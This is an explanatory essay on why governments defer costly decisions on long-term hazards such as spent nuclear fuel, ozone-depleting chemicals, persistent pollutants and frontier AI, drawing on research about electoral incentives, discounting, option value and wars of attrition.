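# Why societies defer decisions on long-term technological hazards, and what ends the delay

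## Long-term hazards and how to judge whether a society has acted on them

A long-term hazard is a harm from a technology that occurs mostly after the people who could prevent it have left office or sold their shares. Nuclear waste is the textbook case, and others include gases that destroy the ozone layer and toxic chemicals that barely break down. In each case, governments and companies had warnings for years before they made a costly decision. Deferral means postponing such a decision, by choice or because nobody can get one approved, while the hazard continues or grows.

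Artificial intelligence fits a little awkwardly among these hazards because some forecasters put its gravest risks years away, not decades. If they are right, many of the executives and officials making decisions today will still be in their jobs when the results arrive, unlike almost everyone who approved a nuclear reactor in 1970. Societies may still learn from the older hazards how commitments last or lapse, but they can't assume they have a generation to apply those lessons.

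Thomas Hale, a professor of public policy at Oxford, uses the stricter term "long problems", which he defined in an interview with Lucile Maertens as those "whose cause and effect span more than one human generation". His example was the first coal burned in the Industrial Revolution, some of whose carbon dioxide is still in the atmosphere. A definition based on how long people hold office or shares also covers shorter lags. Ministers often last only a few years in a post and a fund may hold a stock for only months, so a harm that takes 15 years to appear falls to later ministers and shareholders.

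### What makes a hazard long-term

The most obvious feature of long-term hazards is the delay between the act and the injury, during which nobody is visibly hurt. Anyone who wants action during that time has to argue from laboratory results, models or a slow trend in some measurement, against people who would bear the burden of action immediately. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Hale's *Long Problems*, he calls this the "early action paradox", meaning that the problems that most need early action are the ones whose effects people cannot yet feel.

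When waste or gas accumulates, each year of deferral adds harm that no later decision can quickly remove. The harm depends on the whole stock that has built up, and this year's releases matter only by adding to that stock. CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, has an average lifetime in the atmosphere of roughly 100 years. If all releases of a gas with a 100-year lifetime stopped today, the share left after *t* years would be about *e*^(−*t*/100), so about two thirds of the gas would remain after 40 years.

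Flüeler (2024), in *Lessons from national approaches*, a comparison of how countries have looked for nuclear waste sites, describes a mismatch between the people who benefit and the people who bear the risk. One district gets the waste from electricity used by the whole country. The generation that ran the reactors had the benefit, but later generations have to monitor the waste and deal with whatever goes wrong. Flüeler adds a gap between experts, who judge whether a site is safe, and lay people, who have to trust that judgement. People not yet born can't vote, sue or organise, so the usual ways of forcing a polluter to pay work badly. The sociologist Ulrich Beck, in a passage Flüeler cites, gave a further reason they work badly, arguing that in the long run nobody can assign the cause or the liability to anyone in particular.

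### Four hazards

Spent fuel, the used fuel from nuclear reactors, stays dangerous for a very long time. Ten years after leaving the reactor, a typical fuel assembly still gives off more than 10,000 rem an hour at its surface, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That is enough to kill an unshielded person within minutes. The most intense radiation fades first, as caesium-137 and strontium-90 lose half their radioactivity about every 30 years. Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half, and about 240,000 years to fall to a thousandth. The world's reactors had discharged about 448,000 metric tons of fuel by June 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA releases interactive tool on global spent nuclear fuel*. About 322,000 tons were in storage, and operators had reprocessed the rest, which recovers usable material but leaves highly radioactive waste. Reactor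 owners look after the fuel until permanent disposal, which usually needs a national government. In the United States, disposal is the job of the Department of Energy, according to *Nuclear Waste Disposal* by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are industrial gases that manufacturers put into aerosol cans, foams, refrigerators and air conditioners. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. The freed chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from harmful solar radiation. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, the loss is worst over Antarctica because a ring of winds traps very cold air there, and the clouds that form in it promote the reactions. The chlorine can stay in the atmosphere for decades or even centuries, according to *NASA and NOAA Rank the 2025 Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Fairly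 few chemical companies made the gases, so they and their governments could do the most to reduce the hazard.

Persistent pollutants are toxic chemicals that break down very slowly and accumulate in the environment or in living things. The best known are PCBs, oily liquids that once insulated electrical transformers, and PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in non-stick coatings and firefighting foams. Persistent pollutants last for years or decades in soil and sediment, and some PFAS hardly degrade at all under natural conditions. Many become more concentrated at each step up the food chain. Depending on the chemical, exposure can raise the risk of cancer or harm the immune system and children's development. Manufacturers, their industrial customers and regulators can stop new releases, but removing what has already escaped is slow and very expensive.

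Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The feared harms include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control over systems that act on their own. No single figure describes how long the hazard lasts. A company can switch off a model it runs itself but cannot recall one it has published for download, and the most extreme outcomes, such as human extinction, would be permanent. A handful of developers, the governments that could regulate them, and their chip suppliers can reduce the hazard most directly. Frontier AI differs in kind from the other three hazards because well-informed people still disagree about whether its worst harms will happen at all, whereas nobody seriously doubts that plutonium is dangerous.

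### Waiting, deadlock and neglect

Flüeler remarks that "postponement" is also a decision. Waiting is therefore not neutral, but some delays are sensible. It helps to ask what is holding the decision up, because a remedy for one sort of deferral may do nothing for another.

A reasoned wait for information means delaying action because useful evidence is on its way. The case for it is strongest when the action would be hard to undo and the hazard grows slowly in the meantime. An outsider can usually recognise such a wait because the people waiting can name the finding that would change their minds, someone is funding the research, and they have set a date to reconsider. If none of this is true, "we need more evidence" is probably an excuse.

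A deadlock is deferral that persists because each party able to end it would rather wait than accept the terms on offer. More research won't break it, because lack of knowledge isn't the obstacle. American policy on spent nuclear fuel is the clearest example. According to HSToday's *GAO Calls for Congressional Action on Spent Nuclear Fuel*, the auditors believed policymakers had been at an impasse since 2010, and the experts they interviewed wanted Congress to act. Other countries have made more progress with their spent fuel. Allison Macfarlane, a geologist and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the United States "at the back of the pack" in Science News' *A Supreme Court ruling on nuclear waste spotlights U.S. storage woes*.

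Neglect can delay a decision even when nobody opposes it, because the people with the power to decide have other things to do and face no consequences for waiting. Such neglect was common in early nuclear policy. Flüeler quotes two speakers at a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva who warned that waste disposal would be one of the main limits on the use of nuclear power. The US Congress did not establish a formal national policy on waste disposal until 1982. That was a long delay for a problem experts had described plainly 27 years earlier, though "neglect" is too strong a word for the whole period because scientists studied disposal in the meantime.

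A society can defer a decision for a good reason and keep deferring it after the reason no longer holds. The governments that wrote the Montreal Protocol exempted ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that real emissions are much higher than assumed. They project that, if nothing changes, 3.6% will leak over the rest of the century and the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes will be delayed by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. The exemption was defensible while 0.5% was the best available estimate, but governments that keep it now will need a different defence.

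### Four outcomes

To ask whether a society "acted" on a hazard is to ask several things at once, and the answers often differ. Four questions separate them:

1. Did someone with the authority to bind others take a decision?
2. Did the decision stay in force through changes of government or market?
3. Did the people responsible carry it out?
4. Did the hazard then fall?

A country can pass a nuclear waste law and still have no repository, a deep underground facility for permanent disposal. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the Department of Energy to start removing spent fuel from power stations by January 31, 1998. The department has still not started. The fuel is at 75 sites in 33 states, according to a House committee memo in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). About a quarter of those sites no longer have a working reactor. The total is about 91,000 metric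 tons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025), and it grows by some 2,000 tons a year. Taxpayers have so far paid $12.2 billion to settle claims by utilities that had to keep storing the fuel.

The answer to the first question is yes, and the answers to the third and fourth are no. The second is harder to answer, because the Act is still law but the Obama administration abandoned the only repository project under it in 2010. A law can remain in force long after the work it was meant to start has stopped, so checking whether it has been repealed isn't enough.

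Hale gives a more general reason to keep the first two questions apart. *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which he points out that opponents of a long-sighted policy need to win only once to block it. Its supporters have to win and then defend the gain indefinitely, because the losers will come back and try to reverse it. The further a problem reaches into the future, the longer the victory has to last. Hale was writing about climate change, but his argument doesn't depend on anything specific to it.

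The last two questions can have different answers for a physical reason, as ozone shows. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat in November 2026, so they have almost finished carrying out the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on these chemicals. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen only about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. Scientists expect ozone itself to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates assume that current policies stay in place, so the hazard will keep falling only if governments keep to the decision for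 another 40 years.

Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise is a more useful test of a policy than comparing one year with the next. The Antarctic ozone hole was small and short-lived in 2025, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes this to the weather, in particular an unusually strong ring of winds, so the change between those two years doesn't show that the treaty has stopped working. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The same kind of comparison guards against giving politicians too much credit for passing a law when a hazard has shrunk because a product went out of fashion.

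Spent fuel needs a different measure, the amount of waste permanently isolated from people, because governments can change that amount but cannot make plutonium decay faster. In 2024 Flüeler put the worldwide total for high-level waste at zero tonnes, though Finland has since licensed its repository. AI has no such agreed measure. One can count laws, published safety policies and developers' tests, but these belong under the first three questions, and the fourth may stay unanswered for AI long after the others have answers.

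### The limits of a few famous cases

Nuclear waste, ozone depletion and persistent pollutants are only three hazards, or perhaps a dozen cases if one counts countries and chemicals separately. There are at least as many possible explanations for success, such as wealth, trust in government, a cheap substitute, a frightening discovery or the wording of a treaty. With so few cases, several explanations will fit equally well. The cases also aren't fully independent. Finland and Sweden, for example, are usually cited as successes with nuclear waste, but Finland's repository uses a design that Swedish engineers developed.

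The sample is also biased toward famous successes. People study the Montreal Protocol because it worked, but anyone who looks only at successes can mistake any of their features for a cause. According to Flüeler, Finland is the only country that has met its own timetable for a nuclear waste repository. It also has a small population, old and stable bedrock, and citizens who mostly trust their institutions, and we can't tell from one case which of these mattered. A partial remedy is to compare a success with a failure involving the same hazard, such as Finland and the United States, and trace who changed their position, when, and what reasons they gave.

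Hindsight is harder to correct for. In the mid-1970s, damage to the ozone layer from CFCs was still a hypothesis, and readers who know about the ozone hole will judge the doubters of that time more harshly than the evidence then justified. Historians rarely study warnings that proved wrong, so the record consists mostly of warnings that proved right, which makes early action look less risky than it was. Verdicts also depend on when they are made. In 2008 the US Department of Energy had an approved site for its nuclear waste repository and had just applied for a licence to build there, so a fair-minded observer would have judged the programme late but progressing.

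## Why elected governments postpone costs that pay off later

Acting early on a long-term hazard is an example of what Alan Jacobs, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, calls a policy investment, a policy that imposes costs now to produce larger benefits later. Jacobs studied why elected governments make some of these investments and postpone others.

### Three hurdles

In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He argues that a government must overcome three obstacles before it adopts a policy with early costs and later benefits: electoral risk, the difficulty of prediction, and resistance from organised groups.

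Imposing a cost now for a later benefit is electorally risky because voters have little attention to spare for politics. They notice a tax rise at once, but they may never connect a disaster that didn't happen with the politician who prevented it. A government therefore imposes such costs only when it has some protection, for example because the opposition is weak or the costs are hard to see. A focusing event, a sudden and visible event that moves a known problem up the political agenda, can also make the costs easier to justify.

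One obstacle to acting early is that officials can't be sure the benefits will arrive, because they depend on a long chain of causes. In 1983 Congress raised taxes and cut benefits in Social Security, the American public pension programme, and official projections showed it staying solvent until 2060. In their 2007 report, the programme's trustees expected the money to run out in 2041. People forecasting the damage from a new chemical have much less evidence than pension forecasters, who have good data on births, wages and deaths.

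Organised groups, such as employers' federations and trade unions, look further ahead than most voters because they pay people to do it, but they usually don't support policy investment. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) argues that when a group sees a loss coming, it would rather have the government move the loss onto somebody else than pay to prevent it, and it will accept an investment only when it can't pass the loss on.

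Britain and the United States fit this argument, but surprisingly, the government with more electoral safety did more to postpone the costs. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government had a huge majority and a divided opposition, about as much electoral safety as a democratic government ever gets. It used that safety to put most of the cuts on future pensioners, with some taking full effect only in 2010, and hardly anyone paid more in the meantime. Presidents Carter and Reagan were in weaker positions, and power in Washington was dispersed, so each group could stop the others from putting the whole burden on it. Americans ended up paying early. The 1977 reform was the largest peacetime tax increase in US history up to then, at over 0.4% of GDP a year for the first four years.

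The 1983 reform does well on the four outcomes. Congress made the decision, later Congresses kept it in place, and after 25 years the programme was still collecting more than it paid out, as planned. The reform delayed the shortfall, though not by as much as forecast.

However, dispersed power does not guarantee foresight. Jacobs expects no policy change at all if voters will punish any cost and every group can block a shift in costs. The veto that stops employers from shifting their costs onto pensioners can also block every other policy change.

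### What a distant harm is worth today

Even a government that faces no election has to decide how much weight to give a distant harm. Economists usually use a discount rate, which reduces the value of a future sum by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A harm of size *H* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *H*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the rate.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing a $1 billion harm 100 years from now is worth about $52 million today ($1 billion divided by 1.03^100). At 7%, it is worth about $1.2 million. An official who uses 3% would therefore spend $10 million to prevent the harm, while one who uses 7% would refuse. The gap grows with time. For a harm 20 years away, the values are $554 million and $258 million, which differ by a factor of about two, compared with 45 over a century.

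People dispute the discount rate partly because they disagree about its purpose. One school bases it on returns from private investment. If capital earns 7% a year, $1.2 million invested today will grow to about $1 billion in a century, enough to compensate the victims of $1 billion in damage, so spending more than $1.2 million to prevent that damage seems wasteful. This argument holds only if someone actually invests the money, leaves it alone for 100 years and then pays it to the victims, which governments don't normally do.

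The other school builds the discount rate from ethical judgements, using the formula *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, where *δ* is pure impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Many philosophers think *δ* should be close to zero, because people's suffering should not count for less if they are born later. With *δ* at zero, *η* at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 2% and the billion-dollar harm is worth about $138 million today. Adding 3% for impatience cuts that to about $7.6 million. The growth term can also be challenged, because it assumes that later generations will be richer, and a bad enough hazard could make them poorer.

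No measurement can settle what *δ* ought to be. A ministry that picks a high rate can therefore present deferral as plain arithmetic, although it has made a moral choice along the way. (Option value, the gain from waiting for information before making a choice that cannot be undone, is a separate argument for delay and doesn't depend on impatience.)

### What voters reward

Politicians often assume that voters give far less weight to the future than to the present, and the best-known evidence that voters do so comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined federal spending records with results from about 3,100 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, paid out after a disaster, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time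 and controlled for nationwide swings.

Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although they estimated that the average dollar prevented $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle. Over the longer run, the estimate rose to about $15, assuming 4% interest and works that lose 6% of their effectiveness each year. These are averages for the projects that the government chose to fund, so the next project on the list would probably return less. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

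The paper's tests suggest an explanation other than the myopia named in its title. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, and the results were much the same whether the analysis covered three years of spending or only the year before the election. Voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but not relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris.

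Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, and were told that extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. State legislatures put only 11 referendums on disaster preparedness to voters between 1990 and 2022, and voters passed 82% of them, compared with about 75% of legislative referendums in general.

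Both studies can be right. The survey told people exactly what each governor had done, but real voters seldom hear about a flood wall that held. People may want prevention and still fail to reward it because they don't know who provided it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who believes that has little reason to advertise a flood wall. Publicity could lower the electoral risk if voters are uninformed, but it would do much less if they were indifferent.

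### Impatience or distrust

In *Does Timing Matter?*, an early version of their 2012 article, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) tested how people judge benefits that are decades away. A representative sample of 1,067 US adults read about a plan to raise Social Security taxes and trim benefits immediately to avoid a later crisis with much larger tax rises and cuts. The researchers randomly varied whether that crisis was 5, 10 or 40 years away.

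Delay moderately reduced support for the plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was about 0.10 lower when the crisis was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away, roughly the same as the gap between people with and without a college degree. Most respondents opposed the plan anyway. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, a survey experiment on policies that take several electoral cycles to pay off, also reported only a slight preference for quicker results.

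Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, concluded that doubt about whether government would follow through explained almost all of the opposition to long-range investment, and that impatience explained very little. Respondents who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for early benefits, so the preference came from people with little trust.

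Distrust can easily be mistaken for impatience because it compounds in the same way. If a voter thinks there is a 3% chance each year that politicians will raid the fund, she will give it an 86% chance of surviving 5 years but only a 30% chance of surviving 40. She may therefore prefer the plan that pays off sooner, even if she values benefits at both dates equally.

"Almost all" is probably too strong, because the researchers could randomly assign the timing but not trust. Trusting people may differ from distrustful people in other ways that affect their patience. The researchers did tell some randomly chosen respondents that experts thought the plan would work, but this raised confidence in its success by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

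Later experiments got around part of this problem by changing who would handle the money. *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) describes one in which Americans considered a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would run the repairs than when Congress would oversee them. Among conservatives, naming local governments instead of Congress doubled support. Putting the revenue in a dedicated trust fund also raised support for several kinds of public investment. Handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to raise support, so the independent bodies that reformers propose to protect policies from later governments might work well and still fail to persuade voters to pay.

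### Electoral rules and bargains with industry

Some rich democracies have done far more than others about the same hazard, a difference that American voters' distrust can't explain. In *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, Finnegan (2019) looked for an explanation in two institutions. One is proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. The other is concertation, in which the government regularly bargains with a few national associations that represent employers and workers.

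Proportional representation makes it safer for governments to impose costs on voters. A party that loses 3% of the national vote loses about 3% of the seats, while under a winner-takes-all system it can lose every seat it held by a narrow margin. Proportional systems also tend to produce coalitions, which make it harder for voters to know which party to blame for a higher fuel bill. The argument implies that governments take better care of the future when voters are less able to punish them.

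Under concertation, a government bargains with the same organised groups year after year and can offer them exemptions or refunds in return for their support. Both sides have reason to keep the bargain because they will need each other again. The first measures may be weak, but they can become stricter over time. Without such bargaining, a government that imposes costs on industry is more likely to provoke a public fight, and industry's allies may repeal the policy when they return to power.

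To test this, Finnegan used estimates of how much a country's combined policies raised the price of carbon-based energy above its market price in 33 economic sectors from 1995 to 2009. Policy was stricter in countries with more proportional elections and more concertation, and strictest in countries with both. Consumers in those countries bore much more of the cost relative to industry, as the theory predicts.

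The pattern is only a correlation. Proportional elections and concertation developed together in much of the rich world, so their effects are hard to separate from each other, or from those of things that often accompany them, such as trust in government. Finnegan also assumes that voters have high discount rates and that politicians need protection from these voters. If distrust is the real obstacle, the correlation could instead arise because a promise made by several parties is easier to believe than a promise made by one. Matto Mildenberger, another political scientist, argues that concertation protects polluters' influence and locks in weak policy. The price data can't fully settle that disagreement, because they measure the costs that governments imposed and not the emissions that followed.

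Climate change also differs from pensions in that no group can keep a stable climate for itself and leave the damage to others, which removes some of the temptation to shift the burden. Nuclear waste falls somewhere between the two, because a majority can't make it less radioactive but can decide whose district gets it.

### Whether democracies are unusually short-sighted

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 2005 that policymakers in democracies are "systematically biased in favour of the present", as quoted in Risk and Regulation's *Enhancing policy farsightedness*. The American pension reforms are a counterexample. Two presidents from different parties, neither sure of re-election, signed laws that imposed large, immediate costs to benefit people who would retire decades later.

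Research doesn't show that elected governments are uniformly biased toward the short term. Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, reviewed 57 studies of policy investment in democracies and found mixed evidence that approaching elections discourage it. In one study of 125 countries, governments produced fewer new environmental laws in the year before legislative elections. In another, members of the US House of Representatives from both parties were more likely to vote for environmental policies before an election, including those who took large donations from oil and gas companies. Local politicians in Canada were no more reluctant to invest in infrastructure when an election was near. Tight budgets reduced investment in infrastructure and research more than in education and childcare.

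Democracies seem to govern more for the long term than autocracies do, which suggests that elections are not the main cause of deferral. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, compared the two using data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. Because a government's motives are hard to observe, they inferred them from results, combining indicators such as the priority given to health, education and other public goods into an index of "long-term benevolence". Democracies scored higher in every decade, by at least 0.85 of a standard deviation after adjusting for other differences between countries.

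Economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and people credit some autocracies with foresight because they have grown very fast. But Millemaci and colleagues found no matching group of autocracies that stood out on the wider index. They suggest that the fast growers were mostly serving the interests of the regime. They acknowledge that countries that become democracies may differ from the rest in ways that no dataset records. Their index also covers schools and hospitals more directly than technological hazards. One of the studies that Ogami reviewed offers a closer comparison, on climate change. It found that democracies passed more climate laws on average than other countries, but noticeably fewer in election years.

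## When waiting is reasonable and when it becomes a deadlock

Economists have formal models of both reasonable waiting and deadlock, which together help explain when a delay makes sense and what might end one that doesn't.

### Waiting for information

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied option value, the gain from waiting to learn more, to wild land. The economist Claude Henry did the same in a separate article that year. People can still clear a forest next year if they leave it alone now, but they can't get the old forest back once they clear it. If they expect to learn more about its value, they may do better to wait, even when clearing it looks slightly better on today's estimates.

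To see how large the gain can be, suppose a new chemical has a 40% chance of doing $200 million of harm and a 60% chance of doing none. The government can prevent the harm by spending $60 million on a substitute, and research will show next year whether the chemical is harmful.

Acting now prevents an expected harm of $80 million (0.4 × 200) at a cost of $60 million, a net gain of $20 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But if the government waits, it will spend the $60 million only if the chemical turns out to be dangerous, in which case it gains a net $140 million. The expected gain from waiting is $56 million (0.4 × 140). The extra $36 million is the option value, which comes entirely from the 60% chance that the chemical is harmless and the government saves $60 million.

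Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that option value has the general form E[max{*A*, *B*}] − max{E[*A*], E[*B*]}, where *A* and *B* are the payoffs from two choices and E is the expected value. It is the expected payoff from choosing after learning the truth, minus the best expected payoff from choosing now. It can't be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. The same formula covers a firm deciding when to build a factory, the kind of problem Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*.

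The example so far assumes that the government can still prevent all of the harm after waiting for the results. Now suppose that a fraction *f* of the harm becomes unavoidable before they arrive. Waiting then nets 0.4 × (200 × (1 − *f*) − 60), or 56 − 80*f*.

| Share of the harm that becomes unavoidable (*f*) | Net gain from waiting ($ million) | Net gain from acting now ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
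| 0 | 56 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 20 |

Waiting is the better choice only while *f* is below 0.45. If the chemical might do $2 billion of harm instead of $200 million, with everything else unchanged, the cutoff drops to 0.045. Uncertainty is therefore a much weaker reason to delay when the possible harm is catastrophic, unless hardly any of it becomes unavoidable during the wait.

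The cutoff also assumes that the research will succeed on time. If there is only a 50% chance that it will settle the question by next year, and the government would have to act then even without an answer, the cutoff falls by half, to 0.225. If the research has no chance of settling anything, the option value is zero. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance behind it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, mentions another respectable reason to wait, which is that the action itself may become more worthwhile later, for example because a cheaper substitute is about to reach the market.

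### Irreversibility on both sides

Hazards that accumulate raise *f*. Suppose a factory would release the chemical at a steady rate for 20 years, nobody can remove it afterwards, and the harm depends on the total. Each year of waiting then makes another 5% of the harm unavoidable. A one-year study is well worth waiting for, but a ten-year study isn't, because half the harm would be unavoidable by the time the study ended.

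Governments that postpone a decision one year at a time can get stuck waiting. If officials sincerely believe that the results will arrive next year, another year of waiting always looks worthwhile, because it costs an expected $4 million and might save $60 million. After nine such years they have lost $36 million, which is everything they could have hoped to gain. Each postponement was reasonable given what they believed at the time, but they were wrong to keep believing a forecast that had already failed several times.

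The cost of acting can be irreversible too. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) gives the example of scrubbers, which coal-burning power stations install to clean their exhaust. If the pollution later turns out to be harmless, the owner can't get the money back. Anyone who appeals to irreversibility therefore has to say whether the lasting damage, which favors acting early, is larger than the sunk costs, which favor waiting.

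In the chemical example, if the government could recover half its $60 million on learning that the chemical was harmless, the cutoff for *f* would fall from 0.45 to 0.225. If it could recover all $60 million, it would have no reason to wait. A temporary restriction that officials can lift next year therefore needs much less evidence than a new factory for substitutes. People who say "we don't know enough yet" often assume both need the same proof.

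Economists have disagreed about which irreversibility matters more in practice. Climate change was the most studied case when Pindyck reviewed the research in 2006. Several models, including Pindyck's own, favoured a slower start because equipment to cut emissions is expensive and long-lived. Models that allowed for a catastrophe could favour earlier and stricter action, but only if more pollution made the catastrophe much more likely. Their builders had mostly assumed the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence. Saphores and Carr, who modelled a pollutant that accumulates, found no simple rule when uncertainty was small, but found that polluters should cut emissions immediately when it was large enough.

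Few people have tried to measure option value for environmental decisions. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, having to give up a year's chance to learn more reduced the amount respondents would pay by over 75%. The sample was small and the payments were hypothetical. Option value may be large in some decisions and trivial in others, so officials who rely on it should estimate it.

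### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why countries let unsustainable budget deficits continue for years after almost everyone had accepted that taxes must rise or spending must fall. They explained the delay as a war of attrition, a model that biologists use for two animals fighting over a prize until one gives up.

In one model of delay, two groups must share a tax bill. Whichever group gives in first pays the larger part, and until then both suffer from the inflation that the deficit causes. Each group knows how badly the delay hurts it but not how badly it hurts the other. A group holds out until *c* = *hG*, where *c* is the cost of waiting a little longer, *h* is the chance that the other group will concede in that time, and *G* is the gain if it does.

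Suppose the bill is $100 million, and the loser pays $80 million and the winner $20 million, so *G* is $60 million. If another year of waiting costs a group $6 million, after subtracting the benefit of paying later, it should hold out as long as it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other will give in that year. If waiting costs $12 million, the chance must be above 20%.

A simpler version of the model, with the same known costs for both sides, also gives the average delay. Each side concedes at a rate of *c*/*G*, because that rate leaves the other side indifferent between waiting and conceding. The first concession then comes after *G*/(2*c*) years on average, or five years with the original numbers. Doubling the cost of waiting halves the delay to two and a half years. Splitting the bill 60 to 40 instead cuts *G* to $20 million and the delay to 20 months. With an equal split,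 neither side gains by holding out, so they settle at once.

Compensation works by narrowing the gap between the loser's share and the winner's. If the winner pays $20 million of the loser's share, an 80–20 split becomes 60–40. But compensation can backfire, because a group that expects a better offer next year has a new reason to hold out. An offer that shrinks with time should therefore work better than one that grows, though a government that has raised its offer before may struggle to convince people that it won't do so again.

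In Alesina and Drazen's model, the groups learn about each other as they wait, not about the problem. A group that suffered badly from the delay would already have conceded, so each month without a concession makes each group more convinced that the other can hold out. Eventually one group gives up hope of outlasting the other and accepts terms it had rejected. If everyone had known from the start which group would concede first, that group would have conceded immediately.

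France in the 1920s fits the model well. In autumn 1922, the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists wanted a levy on wealth. Both opposed the proposal, and parliament did nothing for 18 months while prices rose and investors moved their money abroad. Raymond Poincaré finally ended the crisis in 1926 with a programme quite similar to one he had tried in 1924. By then the right had consolidated its power, and working people bore most of the burden. In the 1930s France had large deficits again but no high inflation, and this time the stalemate lasted until the Second World War. Alesina and Drazen chose these histories to motivate their model, so the histories illustrate the model but don't test it.

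Long-term hazards are prone to this sort of stalemate because most of the people who will suffer from the delay aren't among the people negotiating. The negotiators themselves may feel almost no harm from waiting. Alesina and Drazen expect anything that makes waiting less painful, such as wages that rise automatically with prices, to prolong the delay. By the same logic, keeping spent fuel in safe interim storage at power stations removes much of the pressure to choose a permanent site.

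Alesina and Drazen also suggest that countries settle sooner when groups find it harder to veto terms they dislike. In the American pension reforms that Jacobs studied, though, vetoes seem to have helped the groups settle, because a group has less to gain by holding out when others can block any deal that puts the whole burden on them.

### Why people oppose reforms they would later support

A reform can also fail because people can't tell whether they would gain or lose from it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how this can happen even when everyone is rational, risk-neutral, and aware that the reform would benefit most people.

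In a version of their example with 100 voters and dollar amounts, a reform would give 60 voters $20 each and cost the other 40 $20 each. If everyone knew their own result, the reform would pass 60 to 40. But suppose only 40 of the winners know they will win. The other 60 voters know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining $20 and a two-in-three chance of losing $20, so each expects to lose about $6.67. All 60 vote no, and the reform fails.

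The same kind of uncertainty can lead voters to accept a reform that most of them will regret, but they can repeal it once they see how it affects them. When they reject a good reform, they don't find out how it would have affected them, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Over many votes, this difference favours leaving things as they are.

Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey were unenthusiastic about opening their economies to trade, but became the policy's strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it. A later comment under the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), added another reason such reforms last. People move into the activities that benefit from a reform and then vote to keep it, even if, with full knowledge, they would have opposed it at the start.

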